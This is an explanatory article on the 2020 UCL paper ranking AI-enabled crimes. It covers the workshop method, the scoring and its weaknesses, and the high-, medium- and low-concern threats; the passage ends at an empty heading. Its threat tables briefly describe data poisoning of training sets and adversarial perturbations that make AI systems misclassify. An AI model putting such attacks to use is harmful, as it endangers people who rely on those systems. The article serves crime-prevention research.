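# "AI-enabled future crime" (2020): how a UCL workshop ranked the criminal uses of AI

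## The project, the workshop and the four criteria

*AI-enabled future crime* is a paper by Matthew Caldwell, Jerone Andrews, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin of University College London (UCL), published in the journal *Crime Science* in August 2020. It ranks 18 kinds of crime that artificial intelligence (AI) might enable within 15 years. The ranking comes from a two-day workshop in February 2019, where 31 people from universities, companies, the police, defence and government judged how much damage each crime would do and how easily a criminal could commit it. Audio and video impersonation using deepfakes ranked highest. Deepfakes are audio, images or video that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. This is the paper's best-known result, and UCL titled its 2020 press release *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat*.

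The Dawes Centre for Future Crime, a research centre at UCL, funded the project. In *AI enabled future crime*, a guest post for the Police Foundation (a British think tank), Florence Greatrix explains that the centre aims to identify new opportunities for crime that changes in technology, society or the environment may create, and to research how to deal with them. This kind of work is usually called horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of future change. The Dawes Trust, a charity, helped to establish the centre. Russell Webster, whom the trustees commissioned to review their work, counts 109 grants to 39 organisations and 14 individual PhD students, totalling over £28 million between 2011 and 2026, the year in which the trust planned to finish spending its funds.

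Shane Johnson, the centre's director, hoped in the press release that policymakers would act before new "crime harvests" (the waves of offending that a new technology can bring) occurred. Johnson also called the study the first in a series on emerging technologies. Andrews, Tanay and Griffin reviewed the literature and organised the workshop, Griffin designed the analysis of the ratings, and Caldwell and Griffin wrote the paper.

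### Earlier surveys of AI crime

Caldwell and colleagues compare their work with several earlier attempts to identify what criminals might do with AI. Two of these are the most useful for understanding what a rating workshop could add.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. They divided the threats into digital, physical and political security. Their subject was wider than crime in the ordinary sense, since it included surveillance and propaganda by authoritarian states. They too began with a workshop, in Oxford in February 2017. On the first day the participants discussed security scenarios and then possible defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, but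 nobody rated the threats against one another.

King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, reviewed the academic literature instead. In October 2017 they searched five databases for work on AI and crime, and found plenty on using AI to prevent crime but little on using it to commit crime. They then searched by area of crime, using the areas in *Archbold*, the core reference book for criminal lawyers in the United Kingdom. They kept an act in the review if it was plausible with existing technology, AI was essential to it, and domestic law already made it a crime.

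King and colleagues found significant results in five areas: commerce and financial markets, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and a group covering theft, fraud, forgery and personation. Nine other areas, including firearms, money laundering and motor vehicle offences, had none. The researchers described the threats in each area without ranking them. They also noticed that homicide and terrorism were missing from the literature, although they thought weaponised drones and self-driving vehicles were good reasons to study both.

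That gap shows the limit of a literature review, which misses whatever the literature misses. Workshop participants can discuss a terrorist attack even if nobody has published on it. The UCL delegates did so, and placed driverless vehicles used as weapons in their highest group. They also compared crimes with one another, which neither earlier survey had attempted, so someone with a limited budget for prevention could see which crimes a mixed group of practitioners and researchers feared more than others. The workshop looked up to 15 years ahead, three times as far as Brundage and colleagues. The drawback is that the answers depend on who attended. Greatrix calls the results "necessarily speculative" and a reflection of the participants' own thoughts. The authors take a similar view, and treat all these surveys as complementary because they believe there is no single set of correct answers.

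### The preparatory review

Before the workshop the UCL team collected examples of existing or predicted dealings between AI and crime. They read academic papers and news reports, and they also went to fiction and popular culture, which they regarded as a barometer of current anxieties. They then sorted the examples into three categories, and one example could sit in more than one:

- defeating AI, such as breaking into a device that face recognition protects
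- using AI to prevent crime, such as spotting fraudulent trades on a financial market
- using AI to commit crime, such as blackmailing someone with a deepfake video

The second category belongs in a catalogue of threats because criminals will want to get round any AI system that protects against them, which makes each of these systems a potential target.

The team also gave each example one or more of twelve looser tags for the technology or weakness involved. These included robotics, biometrics and fake content, along with less obvious tags such as "precognition" and "AI blowback". Another tag, "Computer Science not AI", seems to have been used for cases that did not involve AI. The team later refined and merged the tags into the themes of the workshop sessions, and gave the delegates the sorted examples as slides.

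"AI-enabled future crime" draws a different distinction, between three ways AI can be involved in a crime. AI can be the tool, as when a criminal uses it to predict people's behaviour and find their weak points, to fake compromising material, or to do something too dangerous or too fast for a human. The crime may still be an old one, such as theft or extortion. AI can also be the target, as when an offender wants to get past a protective system, avoid detection after the fact, or make a trusted system fail to cause damage or undermine public confidence.

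Finally, AI may be only the context for a crime. The fraud works because the victim believes that AI can do something, when either it cannot or the fraudster is not using it. For example, a company might sell a worthless security scanner as "AI". King and colleagues would presumably have left that case out, since the scanner contains no AI and so AI is not essential to it. "AI-enabled crime" in the UCL sense covers all three categories. The authors point out that these overlap, because an attack on one AI system may need another to carry it out.

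They expected most of the trouble to be digital, with AI more useful for bank fraud than for a pub brawl. They did not find this reassuring, because so much of finance, politics and social life now runs over computer networks. In the press release, Caldwell pointed out that people can also share, repeat and sell the techniques of digital crime. A criminal who lacks the skill to build an AI attack may be able to buy one.

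### The delegates and the sessions

UCL calls this kind of event a "sandpit", and the Dawes Centre has kept using the format. An invitation from techUK, the British technology trade association, describes one planned for December 2024 on crimes involving social robots. It has the same outline, with a literature review followed by two residential days with experts from different sectors. The experts don't need to prepare anything or know every part of the subject.

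Of the 31 delegates in 2019, 14 were academics, 7 came from the private sector and 10 from the public sector. The academics worked in security and crime science, computer science or public policy, at universities including UCL, Bristol and Sheffield. The companies and trade bodies included iProov, which makes face-verification software, the Polish data company Synerise, and the British Retail Consortium. The public bodies included the Home Office, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the College of Policing. Most delegates were based in the United Kingdom. The authors mention three exceptions, all private-sector delegates from Poland.

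The press release describes the delegates as people with expertise in AI, which is a little generous. The authors had invited them for their interest and expertise in the theme of the workshop, AI and future crime, and a retail or policing specialist could qualify without knowing much about machine learning. That is one reason why the organisers spent the first of the five sessions on a general briefing about AI and its recent progress. The other four sessions each had a theme:

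- Patterns & Predictions
- Fake Content
- Snooping, Biometrics & beating AI
- Autonomy: Vehicles, Robots & Software

Each themed session began with a talk on the state of the relevant technology and on crimes the organisers had thought of in advance. The delegates then split into six groups of four to six people, each with a balance of academia, government and industry. Each group independently rated the crimes that belonged to the theme and could add others.

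The organisers asked for a broad view of what counts as crime. An act did not have to be illegal in 2019, because they assumed that the law could adapt. King and colleagues followed the opposite rule. The broad view makes sense over a 15-year horizon, because a list restricted to existing offences would leave out any harm that legislators had not yet addressed. It also allowed the list to include some borderline conduct, such as manipulating a video site's recommendations to steer viewers towards propaganda, which may break the site's terms of service without breaking any law.

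Countermeasures were not on the agenda as such. Delegates discussed them only as far as they needed to in order to judge how serious a threat was. (The 2024 event, by contrast, had a catalogue of countermeasures among its goals.)

### The four criteria

The organisers had settled on four criteria during the preparatory review, and every group used them.

- Harm is damage to victims or to society, and terror counts as a form of harm. One person's financial loss is harmful in this sense, and so is a loss of trust in public institutions.
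- Criminal profit is the degree to which the crime achieves what the criminal wanted. That may be money, but it may equally be terror, injury or a ruined reputation.
- Achievability is how feasible the crime is, given the readiness and availability of the technology and the work of collecting data or engineering a system. Delegates might ask whether it required very expensive hardware, or access to classified information.
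- Difficulty of defeat, which the authors call "defeatability", concerns the measures that could prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable. In the authors' example, a crime that a company such as Google could block without anyone noticing is easy to defeat. One that would require every computer user in the world to own a biometric scanner is not.

"Profit" here means achieving whatever the criminal wants, which may not be money. A terrorist wants to cause harm, so in that case the harm and profit criteria measure nearly the same thing. The two can differ in other crimes. For example, if a blackmailer wants only to be paid but destroys someone's reputation along the way, the lost reputation counts as harm but not as profit.

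The authors admit that the four criteria are not strictly independent, but they told the groups to rate each one separately because a crime can be easy to commit and bring in nothing, or be very hard both to stop and to carry out. A single rating of "seriousness" would hide such differences. For harm, they told delegates to assume that the crime had succeeded. Otherwise an improbable crime would lose marks under both achievability and harm, distorting the combined score that the authors later calculated from all four ratings.

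The name "defeatability" is easy to misread, because a high rating means that a crime is hard to stop. Higher ratings are worse on all four scales. *AI-enabled future crime* uses the clearer phrase "difficulty of defeat" in the caption to a chart, where the worst crimes sit at the upper right, "both very harmful and hard to defeat". The same caption uses "defeatable" in its everyday sense for crimes near the bottom of the chart, so a defeatable crime is one with low defeatability.

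### Q-sorting

The groups turned their discussions into ratings using a simplified form of q-sorting, a technique that goes back to the psychologist William Stephenson. In q-sorting, people rank items by placing them on a grid with few places at the extremes and many in the middle.

Each group had four grids, one for each criterion. Each grid had 16 ten-centimetre squares, arranged in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The leftmost column was for the least worrying crime on that criterion (for example, the least harmful or the easiest to defeat) and the rightmost was for the most worrying. Delegates wrote each crime as a short phrase, such as "AI snake oil", on a sticky note the size of a square.

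The grids started empty and filled up as the sessions went on. If a group had put a crime in the single square at the far right of its harm grid and a later briefing introduced a worse one, the group had to move the first crime to the left to make room. If the next column was already full, something there had to move too. The organisers encouraged this rearranging. Positions on the grid are always relative, so a crime at the far left of the harm grid may still do a good deal of harm, only less than the others. Height within a column has no meaning. *Is the coastal future green, grey or hybrid?*, a study of attitudes to flood management in the United Kingdom, applies the same two rules to its own grid.

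The authors preferred the grid to a complete ranking because they found it easier, quicker and more effective. Delegates could concentrate on the outliers and spend less time on comparisons in the middle, where judgements are unreliable anyway. A complete ranking of 16 crimes requires ordering 120 pairs. The grid leaves 14 of those pairs tied, 12 of them in the three middle columns. That is a modest saving, so the greater benefit was probably that delegates did not have to argue over whether a middling crime was ninth or tenth. Delegates reported that the method helped. The organisers allowed enough time for each group to discuss every crime and agree on a joint assessment.

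The filled-in harm grid that appears in the paper is only an illustration, and does not reproduce the ranking of any group.

*Evaluating meaningful impact of Patient and Public Involvement*, a study of researchers and young people with chronic conditions, describes the usual procedure for the full technique, Q methodology. Between 40 and 60 people each sort 20 to 100 statements on their own and explain their choices, and a factor analysis then identifies clusters of people who sorted in similar ways. The UCL team used only the grid. Mixed groups did the sorting, so readers cannot tell from the ratings whether the police delegates, for example, saw the threats differently from the computer scientists.

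## How the ratings became a ranking, and where the method is weak

### From grids to scores

After the workshop, the authors copied the positions on each group's four grids into a spreadsheet and scored the columns from −3 on the left to +3 on the right. On the harm grid, for example, a crime in the single square at the far right got +3, and a crime anywhere in the middle column got 0.

The groups could add crimes of their own, so some entries overlapped. The authors merged the ones they considered similar enough, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and recorded the mean position. This can change a result. If a group had rated swarms +3 for harm and single drones 0, the merged crime would get +1.5, which doesn't match the group's rating of either.

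The authors then averaged each crime's positions across the groups. They also reported the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the groups' ratings, to indicate how much the groups agreed.

Next they standardised the averages, rescaling them so that each criterion had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crime averaged +2 for harm, and that the harm averages of all the crimes had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The crime's standardised harm would be (2 − 0.2) / 1.2 = 1.5, which means its harm average was 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

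Standardising matters because the groups' scores cancel out when they disagree. If three groups put a crime at +3 and three put it at −3, it averages 0. Without standardising, a criterion that divided the groups would have averages bunched around the middle and so have little influence on any total. Standardising gives all four criteria the same spread, but it also magnifies the noise in the criterion the groups disagreed about most.

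Each crime now had four values, which the authors combined into a threat severity score:

threat severity = min[achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + criminal profit]

"AI-enabled future crime" treats achievability plus difficulty of defeat as the likelihood that someone could carry out the crime successfully, and harm plus profit as its negative impact. A crime's score is the smaller of the two sums, so only crimes that are both likely and damaging score high. An easy but trivial crime scores low, and so does a disastrous one that hardly anyone could commit.

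Finally, to avoid "spurious precision", the authors sorted the crimes into eight levels with a roughly bell-shaped distribution. *Comparing the Relative Danger of AI-Aided Crimes*, a blog post by the IT support company Argentum IT, describes each level, and the levels appear to hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes. That makes 20, although "AI-enabled future crime" gives the total as 18. The paper also describes 20 crimes, six under "high", eight under "medium" and six under "low", which fits the top three, middle two and bottom three levels. If the authors filled the levels to a fixed pattern, as seems likely, six crimes would have been labelled "high" however mild the whole list was.

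The list had either 18 or 20 crimes, but each grid had only 16 squares. A group could not have placed every crime without putting more than one note in a square, so some of the averages probably use ratings from fewer than six groups.

### A worked example

The three crimes in this table are invented, and so are their standardised values.

| | Crime A | Crime B | Crime C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
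| Criminal profit | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Achievability | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Difficulty of defeat | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Harm + profit | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Achievability + difficulty of defeat | 0.9 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| **Threat severity score** | **0.9** | **−1.2** | **1.0** |
| All four values added | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Under the paper's rule C comes first, narrowly ahead of A. If all four values are simply added, A wins comfortably.

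The difference arises because a high value can offset a low one only within the same pair. A is easy to defeat (−0.6) but very easy to commit (1.5). These values belong to the same pair, so the second makes up for the first. B has the same impact as A but scores −1.2 because it is so hard to carry out. Raising its harm from 1.0 to 3.0 would not change that score. In a calculation of expected loss, which multiplies probability by damage, a large enough disaster can outweigh a small probability.

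Small changes can also reverse the order of A and C. If one group out of six had put A one column further to the right on its difficulty grid, A's average would have risen by a sixth of a column, or about 0.14 after standardising with the same spread of 1.2. A would then have scored about 1.04 and overtaken C. Sorting the crimes into levels puts many such near-tied crimes together, but it still separates those on either side of a boundary.

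### The limits the authors state

Caldwell and colleagues admit that it was unclear how to weight the four criteria against one another, and they call their approach "only broadly indicative". They also admit that the criteria were imprecise, since harm and profit mean different things for a large terrorist attack and for embezzlement. They do not think the two kinds of crime are really comparable, although both went on the same grid.

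The crimes varied in scope as well. "Burglar bots" are small robots that get in through a letterbox or cat flap to fetch keys or open a door. "Disrupting AI-controlled systems" covers anything from power failures to a breakdown in food supplies. A broad category like that has an advantage in the harm ratings because delegates can think of its worst case. The authors believe the grid's coarse columns reduced this problem somewhat.

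Six groups were also too few for a detailed analysis of how the groups differed, so the authors used simple averages. They kept no systematic record of the discussions, so any reasons the paper gives for the delegates' ratings are based on the organisers' impressions.

"AI-enabled future crime" acknowledges that current events influenced the ratings, especially anxieties about electoral interference, disinformation and the erosion of liberal democratic norms, and that some of these concerns may turn out to be "transient or parochial". During the workshop, *The Guardian* reported on a text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release. The paper cites this story to support the high achievability rating of AI-written fake news. A news story can be good evidence, but a workshop held a month earlier would not have had this one.

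### What follows from the design

Some further weaknesses follow from the design, though the paper does not spell them out. The most basic is that the final scores, like the positions on the grids, are relative to the rest of the list. Standardising sets the average score on each criterion to 0, whether the crimes listed are catastrophic or minor. A score of 1.0 therefore does not correspond to a particular probability or amount of damage. Adding five trivial crimes to the list would make all the others look worse. For the same reason, repeating the exercise in 2026 could show that one crime had overtaken another, but not that AI-enabled crime as a whole had become more serious.

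Terror counts as both harm and profit, so it can enter the impact sum twice. The minimum rule limits the effect, because a higher impact sum raises the final score only when impact is the smaller of the two sums. The delegates also distinguished between the two criteria, rating attacks with driverless vehicles as highly harmful but only moderately profitable, even when the goal was terror.

The number of victims was not a separate criterion, so it could affect the ratings only as part of harm. The authors report that delegates typically rated severe harm to one person below harm to many people, even when the harm to each of the many might be smaller or ill defined. AI-assisted stalking got a low harm rating for this reason. The authors stress that it can be extremely damaging, but say it focuses on single individuals and cannot operate at scale. That reasoning seems to confuse the number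 of victims per offence with the total number of victims. A crime with one victim at a time can still do a great deal of harm in total if many people commit it.

The organisers also had a good deal of influence on the ranking, since they chose the delegates, suggested many of the crimes, gave the briefings, merged the entries and designed the score. The six groups rated the crimes independently but had heard the same briefings, so a narrow interquartile range is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had had no contact with each other or shared information. The choice of delegates matters too, because a face-verification company such as iProov knows a lot about impersonation and also has a commercial reason to take it seriously.

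A crime ranks higher if it is harder to defeat, but that difficulty may also make it a poor place to spend money on prevention. The authors address this in a separate chart, which plots difficulty of defeat against harm. They suggest that the most promising targets are the crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat, which is a different policy from working down the ranking from the top.

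### Criticism of similar methods

Published criticism of this calculation is hard to find. Later authors tend to cite the paper for a general point. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) cites it to support the statement that people use AI to commit crime, and *The New Actor*, an article on AI in criminal justice, cites it on AI as an instrument that changes what criminals can do. But similar methods have drawn a good deal of criticism, and much of it applies here.

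*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with risk matrices, the tables that turn ratings for frequency and severity into an overall level of risk. The central objection is that these ratings are ordinal, meaning they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. The step from +2 to +3 on a harm grid may be the same size as the step from 0 to +1, or a hundred times larger. Adding ordinal ratings is therefore undefined, and Krisper considers any rule for combining them arbitrary, along with the thresholds that divide the results into levels. The UCL calculation averages ordinal positions, adds them and then sorts the results into levels. Standardising does not help, because it rescales the numbers without supplying the missing distances.

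In one of Krisper's examples, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would rate the small spill as a medium risk and the large one as a high risk, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. The low harm rating for stalking may contain the same kind of error, because a small harm per incident can add up to a large total.

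Krisper also warns about correlated factors, and harm and profit are probably correlated. The sum of two standardised criteria has a standard deviation of about 1.4 if they are uncorrelated and about 1.9 if their correlation is 0.8. The impact sum may therefore spread more widely than the likelihood sum, and the minimum rule would then push low-impact crimes further down the list than unlikely ones.

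Krisper recommends estimating a plausible range for each quantity in real units, such as money lost per year, and simulating the outcomes. This is good advice for fuel leaks, but in 2019 it would have been much harder to follow for burglar bots or market manipulation by AI, because there were hardly any cases to count. Wide ranges would have shown the uncertainty, but they would still have been guesses. A ranking with rough levels seems reasonable for a first look at a new field, as long as nobody does further arithmetic with it.

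Zoutendijk (2010), in *Organised crime threat assessments*, found that most official assessments of organised crime gave too little detail about their definitions to guarantee that their results were reliable or valid. Zoutendijk also argued that deciding what counts as a threat is fundamentally a normative decision, which analysts and scientists should not make alone. "AI-enabled future crime" gives more detail, since it publishes its criteria and formula, but the normative objection applies to it in full. Whenever the delegates placed a note on the harm grid, they were answering moral and political questions, such as whether one ruined life matters more than a slight loss of public trust among millions.

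The choice of method can matter in practice. Mulholland and Cole compared two methods that police already use to assess the risk from organised crime groups, one based on a group's attributes and the other on the harm it does. The two methods' assessments of largely the same 17 groups correlated only moderately.

The UCL groups each had to agree on a joint position, which reduced 31 opinions to six at most and may have favoured confident speakers. Other exercises have collected individual ratings. Bonnie Wintle, who runs horizon scans of scientific and environmental issues, explains in eLife's *Talking Points* that participants discuss each issue in a workshop and then everyone rescores it. *A scoping study of crime facilitated by the metaverse*, a later Dawes Centre paper by Gómez-Quintero, Johnson and colleagues, used anonymous ratings. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*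 drew on 272 experts and used the Delphi method, in which participants usually give their ratings without knowing who the others are. Joint ratings have some merit, though, because a retail specialist who has just heard a computer scientist explain what is feasible will probably make a better judgement than one who rates alone.

These weaknesses matter less because "AI-enabled future crime" makes fairly modest claims for its results, presenting them as a "snapshot of prevailing concerns" and a worthwhile perspective on the relative severity of plausible threats. The objections to the arithmetic also affect some results more than others. Audio and video impersonation scored highly on all four criteria, so it would rank at or near the top under almost any sensible rule. Driverless vehicles used as weapons are more like crime A in the example. Delegates thought such attacks highly achievable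 but relatively easy to defeat, and a rule that did not let the first rating make up for the second could have ranked them much lower.

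## The threats rated high, medium and low

The paper gives a total of 18 crimes but describes 20, and both numbers carried over into other accounts of the study. The authors do not explain the difference. University College London's press release and Greatrix both give 20, while some press reports give 18, including Vice's *Experts Ranked AI-Enabled Future Crimes, From the Most Threatening to the Least* (2020) and Wells's *2035's biggest A.I. threat is already here* (2020). The better number is 20, because all 20 crimes have a description and a place in the high, medium or low group.

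According to Argentum IT's description of the eight levels, audio and video impersonation is alone at the top. Tailored phishing and driverless vehicles share the second level, although the paper discusses driverless vehicles second. The third level holds large-scale blackmail, AI-authored fake news and the disruption of AI-controlled systems. The paper puts military robots in the medium group, although Vice names them among the top threats.

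### The six threats of high concern

This table gives the delegates' ratings of the six crimes, in words close to the authors' own.

| Crime | Harm | Criminal profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | High, but the lowest of its four ratings | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Just above average | High | High | High |
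| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
| AI-authored fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

Impersonation is the only crime the delegates rated high on all four criteria. The authors credit much of the recent progress in deepfakes to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two machine-learning systems against each other. A generator produces fake images or sound, and a discriminator learns to find the flaws, which helps the generator improve. In 2019 GANs could already produce a convincing impersonation that followed a fixed script, and the authors expected interactive ones to come next.

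The delegates imagined criminals posing as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, or phoning to ask for access to a secure system. They also discussed fake videos of public figures behaving badly. Greatrix mentions that criminals in Mexico had already tried the family fraud with actors playing the relatives, so a deepfake would only replace the actor.

Researchers had had some success detecting deepfakes with software, but the authors doubted that this would work in the longer term. One possible reason is that a better detector can also be used as a better discriminator to train the next GAN generator. Fakes can also spread by many uncontrolled routes. The authors concluded that the only effective defence might be a change in people's behaviour, such as a general distrust of video. But they count such distrust as an indirect harm of the crime, since people could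 then dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, and criminal investigations and political institutions both depend on evidence that people believe.

Of the four ratings given to deepfakes, profit was the lowest, even though they cost little to make. Individuals are the easiest to rob this way but usually have less to steal than institutions, and the effect of a fake video of a politician is uncertain.

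On driverless vehicles, "AI-enabled future crime" cites attacks with ordinary vehicles in Nice and Berlin in 2016 and in London, Barcelona and New York in 2017. Such attacks take little organisation, and in most countries a vehicle is much easier to get than a gun or explosives. With driverless vehicles, a terrorist would not have to recruit drivers, and one person could carry out several attacks or coordinate a large number of vehicles. The paper acknowledges that the attacker would have to override the safety systems, which takes more skill than driving into a crowd. Fully driverless cars were also not yet available in 2019. The delegates still rated the crime highly achievable, so they were probably thinking of the later part of the 15-year period. They considered it fairly easy to defeat because barriers and traffic restrictions work whether or not a vehicle has a driver.

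Phishers send messages that seem to come from a trusted sender, such as a bank, to obtain passwords or install malicious software. In 2019 most sent one generic message to huge numbers of people and relied on a few replies. Spear-phishing, where the criminal studies one target and tailors the message to them, is more convincing but takes too long to do in bulk. AI could automate it by drawing on a target's social media or copying the style of someone the target trusts. It could also vary the wording, record which versions get replies and adjust the next batch. Greatrix notes that such experiments would cost almost nothing. The delegates rated the harm only just above average because phishers mostly want money.

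Large-scale blackmail would work in a similar way. A traditional blackmailer has to find damaging evidence about someone, which is worthwhile only if the victim will pay more than the evidence cost to get. AI could search email logs, browser histories or social media for many people's weak points and tailor a threat to each person. As an invented example, suppose a victim who gives in pays £500. If researching each target takes £50 worth of the criminal's time, one target in ten must pay for the criminal to break even. If software does the same research for 10p, the criminal breaks even when one target in 5,000 pays.

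The delegates rated blackmail hard to defeat because victims are reluctant to come forward. They thought it less achievable than phishing because it needs a lot of data and several AI techniques working together. The authors describe a crude form that needs neither, the "sextortion" email, in which the sender falsely claims to have compromising footage from the victim's computer or phone and hopes that some people will panic. They suspected that few paid, but a criminal who can bluff, or use AI to fake the evidence, needs real data less than the achievability rating implies. Blackmail reached the high group because the combined score let its high profit offset its average harm, and its difficulty of defeat offset its fairly low achievability.

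The delegates worried about attacks on AI-controlled systems because organisations often install these systems for efficiency and convenience, without designing them to withstand attack or realising how much depends on them. One method of attack is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input that people often can't notice but that makes the system give the wrong output. The authors thought this weakness might be universal in machine learning, in which case engineers could reduce it but never remove it.

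Achievability lowered this crime's rating, because the delegates believed an attacker would usually need detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. The paper's own briefing on the technology gives some reason to doubt this. Researchers had at first assumed that adversarial perturbations required such access, but later found some that carried over from one system to another, including a few that worked in the physical world. The lower rating therefore seems a little optimistic, at least for systems that take in images or other data from outside.

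The paper defines fake news as propaganda that appears to come from a trusted source. AI could write many versions of a story to make it seem to have many independent sources, and choose the version most likely to affect each reader. In large enough quantities, fake stories also draw attention away from true ones. The delegates did not expect a purely technical solution, partly because the line between fake and real news is vague. The authors thought education had worked best so far, notably in Finland.

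The harm and profit ratings for fake news are hard to reconcile. Delegates rated harm above average because fake news might influence an election. They rated profit below average because it is hard to make money from fake news, except perhaps by manipulating markets, and because its wider effects are uncertain. But criminal profit covers any aim, not just money, so a propagandist who influences an election has profited. The delegates probably assumed success when they rated harm, as the organisers had asked, but allowed for the chance of failure when they rated profit.

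### The medium and low groups

| Crime | What the criminal does | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| **Medium concern** | | |
| Military robots | Gets hold of autonomous robots built for war | Very harmful and profitable, but military secrecy left delegates guessing |
| Snake oil | Sells worthless products as "AI" | Very easy and potentially lucrative, but education and basic checks should stop it |
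| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data so that a system learns a chosen error | Harmful and profitable, but trusted data is hard to change and often checked |
| Learning-based cyber attacks | Uses AI to probe many systems at once, then attacks them together | Harmful and profitable, but delegates were less sure it was achievable |
| Autonomous attack drones | Sends drones that need no pilot within radio range | Potentially very harmful, but physical barriers often give protection |
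| Online eviction | Gets a victim shut out of essential online services | Unprofitable alone, and more worrying alongside other crimes |
| Tricking face recognition | Passes as someone else, for example with a blended passport photo | Mostly helps with small crimes |
| Market bombing | Trades in patterns meant to damage a rival, a currency or an economy | Harmful and profitable, but very expensive and extremely hard to plan |
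| **Low concern** | | |
| Bias exploitation | Games search rankings or video recommendations | Already common and often legal, though AI may make it easier to do and harder to counter |
| Burglar bots | Sends a small robot through a letterbox or cat flap | Small, local crimes that a letterbox cage can prevent |
| Evading AI detection | Hides evidence from police or security AI | Vaguely defined, and delegates doubted it was achievable |
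| AI-authored fake reviews | Promotes or attacks a product with invented reviews | Each campaign has small, local effects |
| AI-assisted stalking | Tracks a person through social media or device data | Affects one person at a time |
| Forgery | Sells fake art or music as genuine | AI could not make convincing physical objects |

Several of the medium threats would be very damaging if they worked, but the delegates rated them below the high group mainly because they doubted that criminals could carry them out. With data poisoning, for example, a smuggler might train an airport X-ray system to miss a certain weapon, or a fraudster might make an automated investment adviser give bad advice and then profit from the resulting change in prices. Market bombing resembles a fictional Cold War plot in which Russia tries to cause a crash by suddenly selling huge stocks of US currency through front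 companies. The delegates suggested that an AI system could learn an effective trading strategy by trial and error, but it would need an accurate simulation of the market to practise on, and nobody knew how to build one.

Snake oil, by contrast, requires almost no technology, because the product does not work. Con artists had already sold expensive, useless equipment to governments and armed forces, and the paper cites an article on the fake bomb detectors in use in Iraq. The authors expected buyers to learn to check such claims, but thought there was an opportunity for fraud until then.

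Face-recognition attacks ranked in the lower half of the medium group, even though Andrews, Tanay and Griffin had themselves written a paper in 2019 on images that let several people pass one identity check.

Vice links the low ratings of forgery, stalking and burglar bots to the age of the technology. That cannot be the main reason, because phishing was not new either and was rated high. Forgery and impersonation are at opposite ends of the list, although both depend on AI's ability to produce fakes. A deepfake is a digital file that most viewers have no way to check, while a forged painting has to exist as a physical object and get past galleries and auction houses, which have dealt with forgers for centuries. The delegates' ratings therefore depended as much on the defences a fake would meet as on how well AI could produce it.

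### Why threats that scale came first

The delegates tended to rate harm to many people above severe harm to one person, which also shaped the high group. According to the abstract, five of the group's six threats either had a broad effect on society or could operate at scale through automation. A phisher or blackmailer can use AI to reach thousands of victims separately, while one attack on a power network or one fake video of a politician can affect a whole country at once. The authors treat driverless vehicles as the exception, but they also describe one attacker coordinating many vehicles, so scale was part of that threat too.

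Stalking is the clearest example of what this preference meant for individual victims. It got a low harm rating because the authors saw no way for it to operate at scale. The category also included domestic abuse, coercive relationships and gaslighting (manipulating people so that they doubt their own memory or judgement). The delegates ranked only forgery below it.

One argument for this judgement is that the workshop was about AI, and AI adds most where automation lets a criminal do something that was impractical before, such as writing a million tailored phishing messages. A stalker can read one person's social media without AI, and is usually interested in a particular victim, so software that could follow a thousand people would be of little extra use.

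But the harm criterion measured how much damage a crime does, not how much of that damage AI adds. The example that "AI-enabled future crime" cites in connection with stalking also undermines the claim about scale. It is a news story about pressure on Apple and Google to remove an app that let men in Saudi Arabia track women. Each user of such an app may control only a few people, but the app can have a very large number of users.

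The same preference may have influenced the discussion of deepfakes. The paper's examples of impersonation are fraud against relatives, access to secure systems and political manipulation. They don't include faked sexual images of private people, although Vice observed in 2020 that people had mostly used the technology for non-consensual pornography. Such images can severely harm one person without any wider political effect.

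### Harm against difficulty of defeat

*AI-enabled future crime* includes a separate chart that omits the combined score. According to its caption, the horizontal axis shows how harmful or profitable a crime is, and the vertical axis shows how difficult it is to defeat. Longer error bars show greater disagreement among the groups.

Most of the crimes of highest concern are at the upper right. Crimes at the lower left are easier to defeat and fairly harmless, which fits the authors' description of burglar bots. "AI-enabled future crime" does not discuss the upper left, where crimes are hard to defeat but do little harm. Evading AI detection would belong there based on its ratings, since delegates thought it would be difficult to counter if anyone managed it.

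The crimes in the lower right of the chart are harmful but defeatable. The authors consider them the most promising targets, since money prevents more harm where a workable countermeasure exists. The delegates rated driverless vehicles and attack drones this way. Street barriers are an especially good investment because they also stop attacks by human drivers. In the upper right, a government could spend heavily on detecting deepfakes, only for the detectors to stop working a few years later. Vice reprinted the chart with a shortened caption that mentions only the upper right, so its readers learned which crimes were most alarming but not where the authors thought prevention would do the most good.

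The chart is only a starting point for a budget, because it leaves out achievability. A harmful crime that is easy to stop looks like an equally good target for spending whether criminals could commit it next year or only in a decade. The chart also doesn't show how much protection is already in place, and a city with barriers around its crowded places may gain little from adding more. Snake oil could be a better target in the short term, even though its overall rating was medium. It was already easy to commit and potentially very profitable, and the authors believed that education and due diligence could stop much of it.

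## Reception, reuse and the record since 2020

### Press and policy

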